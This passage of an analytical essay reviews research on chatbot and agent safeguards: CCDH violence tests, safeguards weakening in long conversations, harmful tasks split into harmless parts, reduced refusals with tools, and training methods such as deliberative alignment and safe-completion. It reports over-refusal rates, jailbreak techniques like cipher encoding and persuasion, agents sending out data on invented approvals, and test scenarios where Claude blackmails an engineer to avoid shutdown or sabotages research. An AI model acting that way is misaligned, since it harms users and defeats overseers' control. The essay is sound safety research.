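| Chatbot | Replies that assisted |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% |
| Meta AI | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | More than 50% each |
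| Snapchat My AI | At most 46% (refused 54%) |
| Claude | 31% (refused 68%) |

Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its replies, a larger share than it refused, so some replies must have discouraged the user without refusing. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

In one conversation, a user asked Claude about revenge on bullies, then about school stabbings, then for a map of a school, and finally where to buy knives in Dublin. Claude refused the last request, citing the pattern of questions, which shows that a model can use earlier messages to judge the intent behind a later one. In a presentation for CCDH, Kaun (2026) argues that Claude's results prove effective guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them.

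Other refusals may not have depended on the earlier messages. My AI told one user that it couldn't provide information about buying guns, and it might have given a hunter the same answer. Gizmodo describes My AI as a wrapper around ChatGPT, yet it assisted less often than ChatGPT did. Snapchat's own instructions or filters could explain that difference. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audits finished products rather than models because each vendor can add filters to the same underlying model.

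The researchers could have measured how much the earlier messages mattered by sending the practical questions alone in a new conversation, but the key findings include no such comparison. The comparison matters because the questions varied so much. A model should refuse to say which kind of shrapnel does more damage even without context, while a request for a school map is alarming only after the messages about violence. The key findings also don't cover how the chatbots treated harmless users, such as a bullied teenager who asks about revenge and later wants a map of his new school, so Claude's low rate of assistance might come with a high rate of over-refusal.

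The scoring was also broad. "Actionable information" included weapons references and location guidance, and Voronoi, a data visualisation site, notes that replies counted as assistance didn't always contain full instructions. With 72 replies, Claude's refusal rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, even if the replies are treated as independent. Chance could explain the 14-point gap between Claude and My AI, but not the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

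OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Google said the test used an older model that no longer powered Gemini. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers. The researchers ran the tests in late 2025, so the percentages describe products that the companies have since changed.

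### Safeguards in long conversations

The CCDH conversations had only four messages. In a much longer conversation, a model may also stop refusing requests that it would have refused at the start. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages.

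OpenAI didn't explain why this happens. A likely reason is that most safety training examples are short, so a conversation with hundreds of messages would be out of distribution even if its last message were familiar.

This weakening is hard to measure because people tend to ask for different things as a conversation goes on. In CCDH's 2025 study *Fake Friend*, which Kaun summarises, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and talked to GPT-4o for two hours. The chatbot gave harmful advice about self-harm after two minutes and wrote a suicide plan after 65. The worst replies came late, but the researchers worked from a list of 20 questions, and the later questions may have been worse too. A fair test would send the same request early in some conversations and late in others.

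In October 2025, OpenAI reported results on a new set of long conversations, which it had based on real situations and selected because its models were likely to fail in them. It estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in these conversations. When users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm, the new version of GPT-5 was safer than earlier versions, and its safety held up better as the conversations grew longer.

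The problem hasn't gone away. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop on self-harm in August 2026 also came in long simulated conversations.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

In the CCDH test, the early messages revealed the user's harmful intent, but other conversations might contain no such message. If each part of a harmful task is harmless by itself, a user can ask for all of them without sending anything that a model should refuse. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes unsafe outcomes that result from several individually plausible requests.

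A safeguard that judges one request at a time can't solve this problem without turning away harmless users. Suppose a task has *n* parts, and harmless people often ask for each of them in the same words. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the chance that the safeguard refuses part *i*. Harmless people who want that part face the same chance of refusal, while someone who needs every part gets them all with probability

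$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

This product is zero only if the safeguard always refuses at least one part, in which case it also refuses everyone who wants that part for a good reason. Refusing each part occasionally achieves little. With five parts and a 10% refusal rate for each, a malicious user gets all five 59% of the time. With up to three independent attempts at each part, the user gets all five 99.5% of the time.

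As with the locked phone, neither a more accurate classifier nor a human reviewer would help if they saw only one message at a time. The safeguard has to use earlier requests too, and it can connect only those it has a record of. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that a pattern revealing a risk may extend across several conversations, and describes reviewers who consider a user's behaviour over time.

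The argument doesn't prove that every harmful task can be divided this way. Some tasks have a part that hardly anyone needs for a good reason, and a model can refuse that part. To divide a task, a user must also know what its parts are and how they fit together, and someone who knows that much gains less from the model's help.

### From answers to actions

A chatbot can refuse a request simply by saying so, but an agent that can search a database or change a file must also refrain from issuing the commands that would carry it out. Two benchmarks from 2024 tested agents' behavior: AgentHarm tested whether they would carry out harmful requests, and AgentDojo tested whether they would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

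*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, compared how often eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters refused AgentHarm's requests in chat and in tool use. In the chat condition, the model had no tools and replied in ordinary text. In a second condition, it could see the tools needed for the harmful task, but the researchers told it to reply in prose. In a third, they told it to use the tools. They worded each instruction in three ways and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

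| Model | Chat | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |

Every model refused less often when it had tools. A system prompt that encouraged tool use without providing any tools made little consistent difference, so the word "agent" didn't cause the drop in refusals. Making the tools visible alone accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop.

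Chat results were a poor guide to behaviour with tools. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b looked about equally safe in chat, but with tools one refused less than a third of the requests and the other nearly four-fifths.

The models still recognised harm. A harm direction computed from activations in chat also separated harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91 (chance is 0.5). The researchers then compared requests with equally strong harm signals. In chat, the models refused most harmful requests even when the signal was weak, but with tools they usually refused only when it was strong. Among the third of requests with the weakest signals, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

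This looks like the loose connection between recognising harm and refusing it that Zhao and colleagues found in chat models, except that here its strength depends on the setting. The harm signal also depended on partly different neurons, the small units that make up each layer, in chat and tool use. In seven of the eight models, switching off the neurons that mattered most to the signal in one setting weakened it more in that setting than switching off the neurons that mattered most in the other. The eighth, gpt-oss-20b, has a different architecture that sends each token through only some of its components, and the researchers couldn't explain its behaviour in the same way.

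Refusals were also easier to overcome in the tool setting than in chat. The researchers took requests that a model refused in both settings and had a program search for text that would overcome the refusal. Within 40 steps, the program succeeded on all the tool requests for Llama-3.1-70B and 20% of them for Gemma-4-12B, but on none of the chat requests for either model.

The two settings aren't perfectly comparable, because a language model judged the chat replies, while a program checked whether the agent had called a tool relevant to the harmful task. An agent could call such a tool without finishing the task, so the drop in refusals may be larger than the rise in harm. The researchers also turned off the models' written reasoning wherever they could. They don't know which stage of training produces the difference.

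### Long tasks with tools

The AgentHarm requests state the harmful aim at the start. *BLINDSPOT*, also from September 2026, is a benchmark for tasks that become harmful later. A language model plays the user, another model acts as the agent, and a simulated workplace records what the agent's tools do. The benchmark has 22 types of attack and 35 scenarios in seven fields, including finance and software. Asif and colleagues collected more than 2,500 runs, which averaged 14.7 turns.

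In one scenario, an employee asks the agent to summarise an internal sales report, which is allowed. Later the employee asks for individual customers' records, mentions a deadline, claims that a manager has approved the request and asks for the data to be sent outside the company. In other scenarios, an approval expires before the agent acts on it, or a file contains hostile instructions. The agent's prompt includes the rules, so the benchmark mainly tests whether the agent keeps following them as circumstances change.

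The researchers tested 13 models. The table shows how often seven of them performed or enabled a prohibited action when the conversation was limited to one, four or eight turns, or allowed to run to its full length. The last column gives the over-refusal rate for permitted tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
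| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 14 | 22 | 29 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 33 |

A one-turn test would have missed most of the failures and made Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol look perfect. Mistral Large 3 had the most under-refusal and the most over-refusal, so the two weren't simply a trade-off here.

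A longer conversation gives the user more chances to make the model fail, so the rise in failures with length doesn't prove that safeguards weaken during a conversation. If Mistral Large 3 had a constant 18% chance of failing on each turn, it would fail in about 95% of conversations with 14.7 turns, far more than the 58% that Asif and colleagues observed. The lower observed rate doesn't show that the model became more careful either, because some scenarios are probably much easier to resist than others.

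A second experiment gives better evidence that length itself matters. Asif and colleagues compared their usual simulated user, which read each reply before writing the next message, with one that couldn't see the replies. All 13 models failed more often when the user could adapt, with the rate rising from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 3% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some agents also refused correctly at first and complied later, though this was uncommon in the strongest ones.

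Asif and colleagues call their results preliminary, and some need caution. They examined when failures occurred in 16 unsafe runs and found that none failed in the first four turns and it took until turn 11 for half of them to fail. But 11 of the 13 models had some failures in the one-turn test, so those 16 runs can't be typical. They also report that Llama-3.3-70B completed 98% of a set of permitted tasks and over-refused 9%. Each run should have only one outcome, so these rates shouldn't add up to 107%. Either they have different denominators or one of them is wrong.

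### When a longer history helps

A common reply to these findings is that a longer conversation should make a model safer, because it gives more evidence of the user's intent. Developers have seen this when they trained for it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to connect earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence with later requests that seem ordinary. To carry warning signs from one conversation to another, a second model writes short "safety summaries", which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious risks.

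In difficult long conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 50% improvement is relative, the starting rate was at most 67%, because a higher one would now exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the starting rate was at most 50%. Either way, the model had failed to respond safely in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, even though they contained the evidence it needed.

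The October 2025 figure of over 95% is consistent with this. OpenAI's published results from that test concern explicit requests for instructions, which a model can recognise as dangerous from the last message. The 2026 tests required a model to recognise that an earlier message had changed the meaning of a later one.

Carrying suspicion forward can also cause over-refusal. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without safety summaries. But few everyday chats resemble the hard cases, such as a person who felt suicidal last month and now needs to know whether two medicines are safe together. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for accuracy, and an inaccurate one could make the model needlessly cautious with someone.

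The reply is weakest when the user controls the history. In *BLINDSPOT*, longer conversations gave the agents more evidence, but much of it was invented approvals and plausible excuses, and every model failed more often. A claim that a manager has approved something is no more trustworthy after ten turns than after one, so an agent should check it against company records before sending data.

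## Training on reasons and on safe outputs

A model trained only on examples has to infer the rule behind them, and it can infer the wrong one. For example, training on the two locked-phone requests could produce a model that refuses because of the word "girlfriend". Developers can make such errors less likely by also training the model on the written rule or the reasons for it. They can also reward any answer that is both safe and useful, rather than rewarding refusal itself.

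### Teaching the policy text

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons why earlier safety training failed. Models had to respond without time to think through difficult cases, and they had to work out the policy from large sets of labelled examples. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series reasoning models, trains a model to recall the policy and reason about it before answering.

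OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. Suppose the training request is the man's question about his sleeping girlfriend's phone. OpenAI puts its policy on that kind of harm into the system prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. In the reasoning, it might write that the phone belongs to someone else, that the policy forbids helping with unauthorised access, and that it should therefore refuse. A reward model that is also given the policy then filters out poor responses.

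OpenAI then deletes the policy from the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model can no longer read the policy, so it has to learn what the policy contains to reproduce the reasoning. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the reward model again has access to the policy when it scores new answers.

Constitutional AI also starts from written principles, but it uses them only to decide which responses are better, so the model is never trained on the text itself. Deliberative alignment also avoids putting the whole policy into every prompt. Doing so would slow the model down, and the model might still miss the relevant rule.

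OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. o1 was better at resisting jailbreaks on the StrongREJECT test and at answering the harmless questions in XSTest. It therefore improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, which a model can't do simply by refusing more or fewer requests overall.

OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to out-of-distribution requests. Its announcement gives no figures for this, but it includes an example in which a user encoded a request by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user asked how to take untraceable payments for a pornographic website so that the police couldn't find him. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message, identified the encoding as a trick, checked the policy on wrongdoing and refused. GPT-4 could read Base64 but had not learned to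 refuse harmful requests written in it, and it often failed to do so. Reasoning can close that gap because a model that has written the request in plain English can apply what it learned from ordinary requests.

Training a model to reason about the policy helps less when the model misjudges what the user wants, as the o1 models did when they treated past-tense requests as questions about history. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed for models that don't reason about the policy, so people would probably develop new ones aimed at the reasoning itself.

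### Unsafe behaviour that survives

Researchers outside OpenAI have used the same method to transfer safe behaviour from one model to another. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers for six smaller open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The teachers were given the relevant policy and wrote reasoning and answers, and the students were trained on this text without the policy.

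Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but they didn't consistently produce safer students. Very small teachers made their students much less capable. When the 14-billion-parameter student learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on maths and general knowledge fell by 48 to 57%.

The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many requests on which a student had failed, more than half of the answers were safe. Unsafe answers still tended to contain reasoning, so learning to reason hadn't been enough to make the answers safe. But the unsafe answers were closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before the training, as measured by KL divergence, which Qi and colleagues also used to study the opening words of a refusal.

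Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose among the eight answers:

$$r^{*}=\arg\min_{r_i}\;\frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(r_i)\cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(r_i)}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}}(r_i)\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}(r_i)\rVert}$$

Here **h**<sub>new</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub>) and **h**<sub>old</sub>(*r*<sub>i</sub>) are the activations of the trained student and the original student at the last token of answer *r*<sub>i</sub>. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so the rule picks the answer that the two versions of the student represent most differently.

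This cut the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three sets of jailbreaks, compared with taking a single answer. The benefit remained after reinforcement learning. Choosing the student's highest-confidence answer instead raised the rate by 46% to 87%.

The method requires eight answers and a copy of the original model. Average scores fell by 7.6% on maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, although Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of general ability as minimal. The rule also picks the most changed answer whether or not the request is harmful. If a harmless question sounds alarming, that answer could easily be a refusal, which tests of maths and general knowledge would not reveal.

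These results are weak evidence about OpenAI's models. OpenAI trains a strong reasoning model on reasoning that the model itself wrote, whereas the students here were small and trained to imitate another model. The results do show that a model can learn to write about safety without reliably acting on what it writes.

### Safety knowledge that refusal training leaves unused

A refusal-trained model that complies with a jailbreak may lack the knowledge to recognise the harm, or it may have that knowledge and not use it. To find out which, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on illegal instructions paired with direct refusals, mixed with ordinary helpful exchanges. They then sampled up to 128 answers to each disguised request and counted the attack as successful only if none of the answers was safe.

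Attacks succeeded much less often as the number of answers grew. For jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, the success rate fell from 45.5% with one answer to 5% with 64. The researchers conclude that the model had enough knowledge to refuse but didn't use it consistently.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that allowing 20 attempts exaggerated the effect of the past tense. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p* each time, the chance that all *N* answers are harmful is *p<sup>N</sup>*. With *p* = 0.95 and *N* = 64, that is only about 4%. A model that refused at random 5% of the time would therefore appear safe on about 96% of requests. The test shows that the model can refuse a request, but not that it understood the request.

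The researchers also explain the failures with a result from the theory of domain adaptation, the study of models that train on one kind of data and face another:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}},p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

The error on new requests is at most the sum of the error on training requests, the distance *d* between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of request, and an error *λ* that no rule available to the model could avoid. The refusal-trained model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of plain illegal instructions and 92% of requests backed by persuasive arguments. If we use 3.5% as an estimate of the training error, *d* and *λ* must add up to at least 88.5 percentage points. The formula doesn't show how much each contributes, but the model's activations suggest that *d* is responsible, because plain illegal instructions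 were clearly separate from helpful ones while the disguised instructions were mixed in with them.

Wang and colleagues therefore trained models to reason before answering. They gave GPT-4o each illegal instruction with guidelines for reasoning in steps, reflecting on its progress, scoring the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and checking those scores before giving a final answer. They used other models to filter out responses that ignored the guidelines or didn't refuse. As in deliberative alignment, they removed the guidelines before training so that the trained models would learn to reason this way without them.

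The table shows attack success rates, as percentages, for models trained on 5,000 illegal instructions and 30,000 helpful exchanges.

| Type of request | 8B, refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal instructions | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Conversation in a pretended cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
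| Persuasive arguments | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| Prompts refined by an attacking model | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

The reasoning method lowered the success rate of every kind of attack, but persuasive arguments still succeeded more than a third of the time. On a different Llama model, persuasive arguments succeeded 4% of the time against circuit breakers and 2% against latent adversarial training, compared with 26% against the reasoning method. Part of the improvement in the table may come from GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning, rather than from knowledge the smaller models already had.

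Adding more examples did not make up for a lack of reasoning in the training data. When the researchers increased the number of illegal instructions from 800 to 5,000, refusal training without reasoning worked better against past-tense requests but worse against jailbreaks shared online, in both sizes of model. The larger set also contained 12 times as many helpful exchanges, which may have made the models more willing to answer. When the training data included reasoning, the larger set worked at least as well as the smaller one against every attack in this comparison.

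The researchers also tested which parts of the guidelines mattered. On the jailbreaks shared online, step-by-step reasoning alone reduced attack success only from 31.5% to 30%. Adding reflection and a safety score brought it down to 11%, and requiring the model to consult that score before answering brought it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, a model could give its draft a safety score of 0 and send the harmful answer anyway. The written reasoning here shows the same gap between recognising harm and refusing it that Zhao and colleagues had found in models' activations.

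Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness with coding, maths and tool-use tasks, which rarely include questions that sound dangerous. The reasoning models did slightly better on average than the refusal-trained ones. But every illegal instruction in the reasoning data led to a refusal, so it would be useful to know how the models treat harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as one about strangling a tangle of Christmas lights.

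### Reasons to answer

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied reasoning to over-refusal. They collected 16,000 requests in 44 categories that look harmful but aren't. One language model wrote a request, another judged whether it was unsafe, and the first revised it in response. The researchers kept a request only if at least one model from a test group refused it and a further check found it harmless. People then reviewed the 1,100 requests set aside for testing.

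Because of this selection, the requests are much harder than real ones. A fixed group of models refused 40.5% of these requests on average, compared with 6% to 20% in four earlier collections. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of them. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%, but it had also refused the smallest share of harmful requests in the XSB test. Reasoning alone didn't explain the difference, since o1 also reasons and complied much less often.

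The other 15,000 requests are for training, and each comes with an example answer in four parts. The answer distinguishes the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and ends with a short summary. For the locked phone, it might explain how owners reset their phones, distinguish this from getting into someone else's phone, and invite the user to explain the situation. Zhang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these answers substantially reduced unnecessary refusals without making models less safe overall.

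Their measure of success, the "useful safety rate", needs careful interpretation because it counts safe partial answers as correct for all requests. It also counts refusals of harmful requests and full answers to harmless ones. A model that gave only safe partial answers would therefore score 100% on both kinds of request, even though many users asking harmless questions would get less than they needed. This approach would work well for truly ambiguous requests but badly for a question about Christmas lights.

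### Rewarding a safe answer

With deliberative alignment, o3 still either answered or refused. It gave figures for igniting fireworks material to a user who sounded like an engineer, but refused a blunter request for the same figures. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 to judge whether its answer would be safe rather than whether the user's intentions were good.

Fine-tuning works as in deliberative alignment, except that it trains the model to respond in one of three ways. If the request is harmless, the model answers directly. If the policy restricts the subject without forbidding it, the model gives a safe-completion, which contains general information but no operational detail. If it can't safely help even in part, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

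The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where the reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

The score *h* measures how helpful an answer is, and *s* measures how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering good alternatives. The safety score is 1 if the answer complies with the policy, 0 if it seriously violates the policy, and in between for minor violations. The scores in the next table are invented.

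| Answer | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with hazardous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with good alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Partial answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for a serious violation. If OpenAI had added them without weights, the hazardous answer would have scored 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Multiplication also rewards safe responses that are more helpful than a bare refusal, which a reward for correct refusals doesn't do.

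The last row shows a weakness in that an answer with a small violation can earn more than a fully safe one if the violation makes it helpful enough. With these numbers, the violating answer's safety score would have to fall below two-thirds before the safe partial answer earned more. The developer therefore has to set the penalties for minor violations carefully, especially where a minor violation might still help someone do harm.

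OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The test used to be whether the user was seeking instructions or advice for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for instance by giving procedures or troubleshooting. A user who openly states a harmful purpose still gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a move in research from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes only how the model refuses, not which requests it refuses. That may be kinder to the user, but a thief and a bereaved son who send the same request would still have to get the same decision about whether to help.

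### Safe-completion in practice

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches in a controlled experiment. They trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differed in many other ways.

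OpenAI's researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each and having a reasoning model grade them. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts but made no overall difference on malicious ones, so other changes to GPT-5 probably account for much of its gain on malicious prompts.

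In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model also did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. That would fit a reward that allows small violations in helpful answers, though they don't test this explanation.

Helpfulness rose for every kind of prompt. In the controlled experiment, it rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3. A model that refused just as often but added helpful suggestions would score much higher.

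Human reviewers provide a more independent check. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five people compared each pair of answers without knowing which model had written them. They also didn't see OpenAI's policy, which matters because OpenAI had loosened it. The table shows how often they judged each model's answer safe and, excluding ties, how often they judged it more helpful than the other's.

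| Model | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

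Severity matters most in subjects such as biology, where one detailed answer could do enormous damage. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or severe harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the total number that could have caused such harm fell proportionally more than the percentage did. For example, if o3 had given 20 unsafe answers in 100 and GPT-5 Thinking 10, about 8.5 of o3's and 1.5 of GPT-5 Thinking's could have caused moderate or severe harm.

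The controlled experiment again showed a more modest result for biology. Safe-completion training left the rate of safe answers about the same and improved helpfulness by roughly half a point. But it made unsafe answers less severe, which is an advantage over refusal training, where a model that fails to refuse tends to answer in full.

### Teaching principles

Deliberative alignment and safe-completion training both use specific policies. A developer can also teach broader principles and hope that the model applies them in situations the policies don't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this approach on the model's own misconduct. They put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it had a goal and an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. These dilemmas differ from refusal tests because no user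 asks Claude to act unethically.

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used chats without tools. The researchers think that in the unfamiliar setting of tool use, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Pathmanathan and Huang's finding that unsafe answers stay close to the original model suggests a similar fallback.

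Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of declining very similar opportunities for misconduct. They then had the model write new responses under a system prompt that encouraged openness and respect for rules, and removed that prompt before training. In these responses the model still declined, but it gave better reasons. The table shows the amount of training data, in millions of tokens, and the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

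| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Declining similar opportunities | 30 | 15% |
| Declining with better reasons | 30 | 3% |
| Declining with better reasons, larger set | 85 | 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

In the last row's examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, someone who protects a power grid from hackers wants automatic defences to cut off more of the network without waiting for human approval. Claude discusses the risks and leaves the decision to the people responsible. The conversation involves no blackmail, and Claude has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Yet training on these examples worked as well as training on the larger set of direct examples, with about one twenty-eighth of the data.

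The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Direct training reduced misconduct in dilemmas like those in the training data but not on separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Refusal training may have the same problem, in which case a model could score well on familiar tests and still fail elsewhere.

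Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. With a large enough collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of it was about such dilemmas. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The researchers also added descriptions of tools the model didn't need to training conversations in which users made harmful requests. Misconduct in the dilemmas then fell faster during training. Models refuse harmful requests much less often when they have tools, and the same change might make them refuse more often, but the experiment didn't measure refusals with tools.

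Other work suggests that a model's background beliefs affect what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned them on identical examples, and the models ended up with different values. In the locked phone case, a model that had read about respecting other people's property might therefore draw a different rule from the two examples than one that had read about protecting people from their partners.

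OpenAI tried a related idea by mixing a small amount of training on good traits, such as truthfulness and concern for people's well-being, into a model's normal reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy and mental health conversations. It is encouraging that general training can reduce sycophancy, since OpenAI's safety tests missed it in GPT-4o. But the count doesn't show how large the improvements were.

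Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't ensure good behaviour by themselves, and that Claude may still misbehave in situations their tests don't cover. They ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's small and mid-sized models and have no systematic evidence about whether the methods will work as well on more capable ones. They also don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards if its training encouraged this.

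### Whether these methods reach unlisted harms

Judging the answer doesn't by itself protect against a harm that the policy leaves out. Suppose the husband asks how to keep his wife locked out of her phone, and the policy covers only intruders. Complete instructions would score 1 for safety and close to 1 for helpfulness, so safe-completion training would give the harmful answer nearly the highest possible reward. Yuan and colleagues assume that every safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written policy. A broad rule against making harmful acts easier might cover the husband's request, but only if the grader identifies locking her out as harmful.

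Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to deliberative alignment. He thinks it works well for correcting mistakes within a fixed written framework but can't correct the framework itself. A model that spends more time reasoning about the framework will follow it more closely, including where it is wrong.

The experiments on reasoning mostly disguised familiar harms, so they don't settle whether a model would recognise a harm that its policy leaves out. A model that decodes a message and then applies the policy has dealt with unfamiliar wording, but the policy already covered the harm.

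Kutasov and colleagues come closer, since training on advice prevented blackmail in scenarios unlike any in the training data. But they had told the model that generated the advice conversations that they were worried Claude might take extreme action to advance its own interests, so they had anticipated the general harm, though not the scenarios. The documents and stories about good behaviour did not target that harm, so they are better evidence that principles can extend beyond harms that were anticipated. Training on them reduced blackmail by about 70%, but the rate was still 19%.

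A direct test would remove a real category of harm, such as controlling a partner through technology, from the policy, the examples and the grader's instructions. Researchers could then train one model on refusals, one on policy reasoning and one on broad principles, and compare their responses to harmful requests in that category and to harmless requests on the same subject. If the model trained on principles refused many more of the harmful requests than the other two, without refusing more of the harmless ones, training on principles would have achieved something that applying listed rules more flexibly can't.

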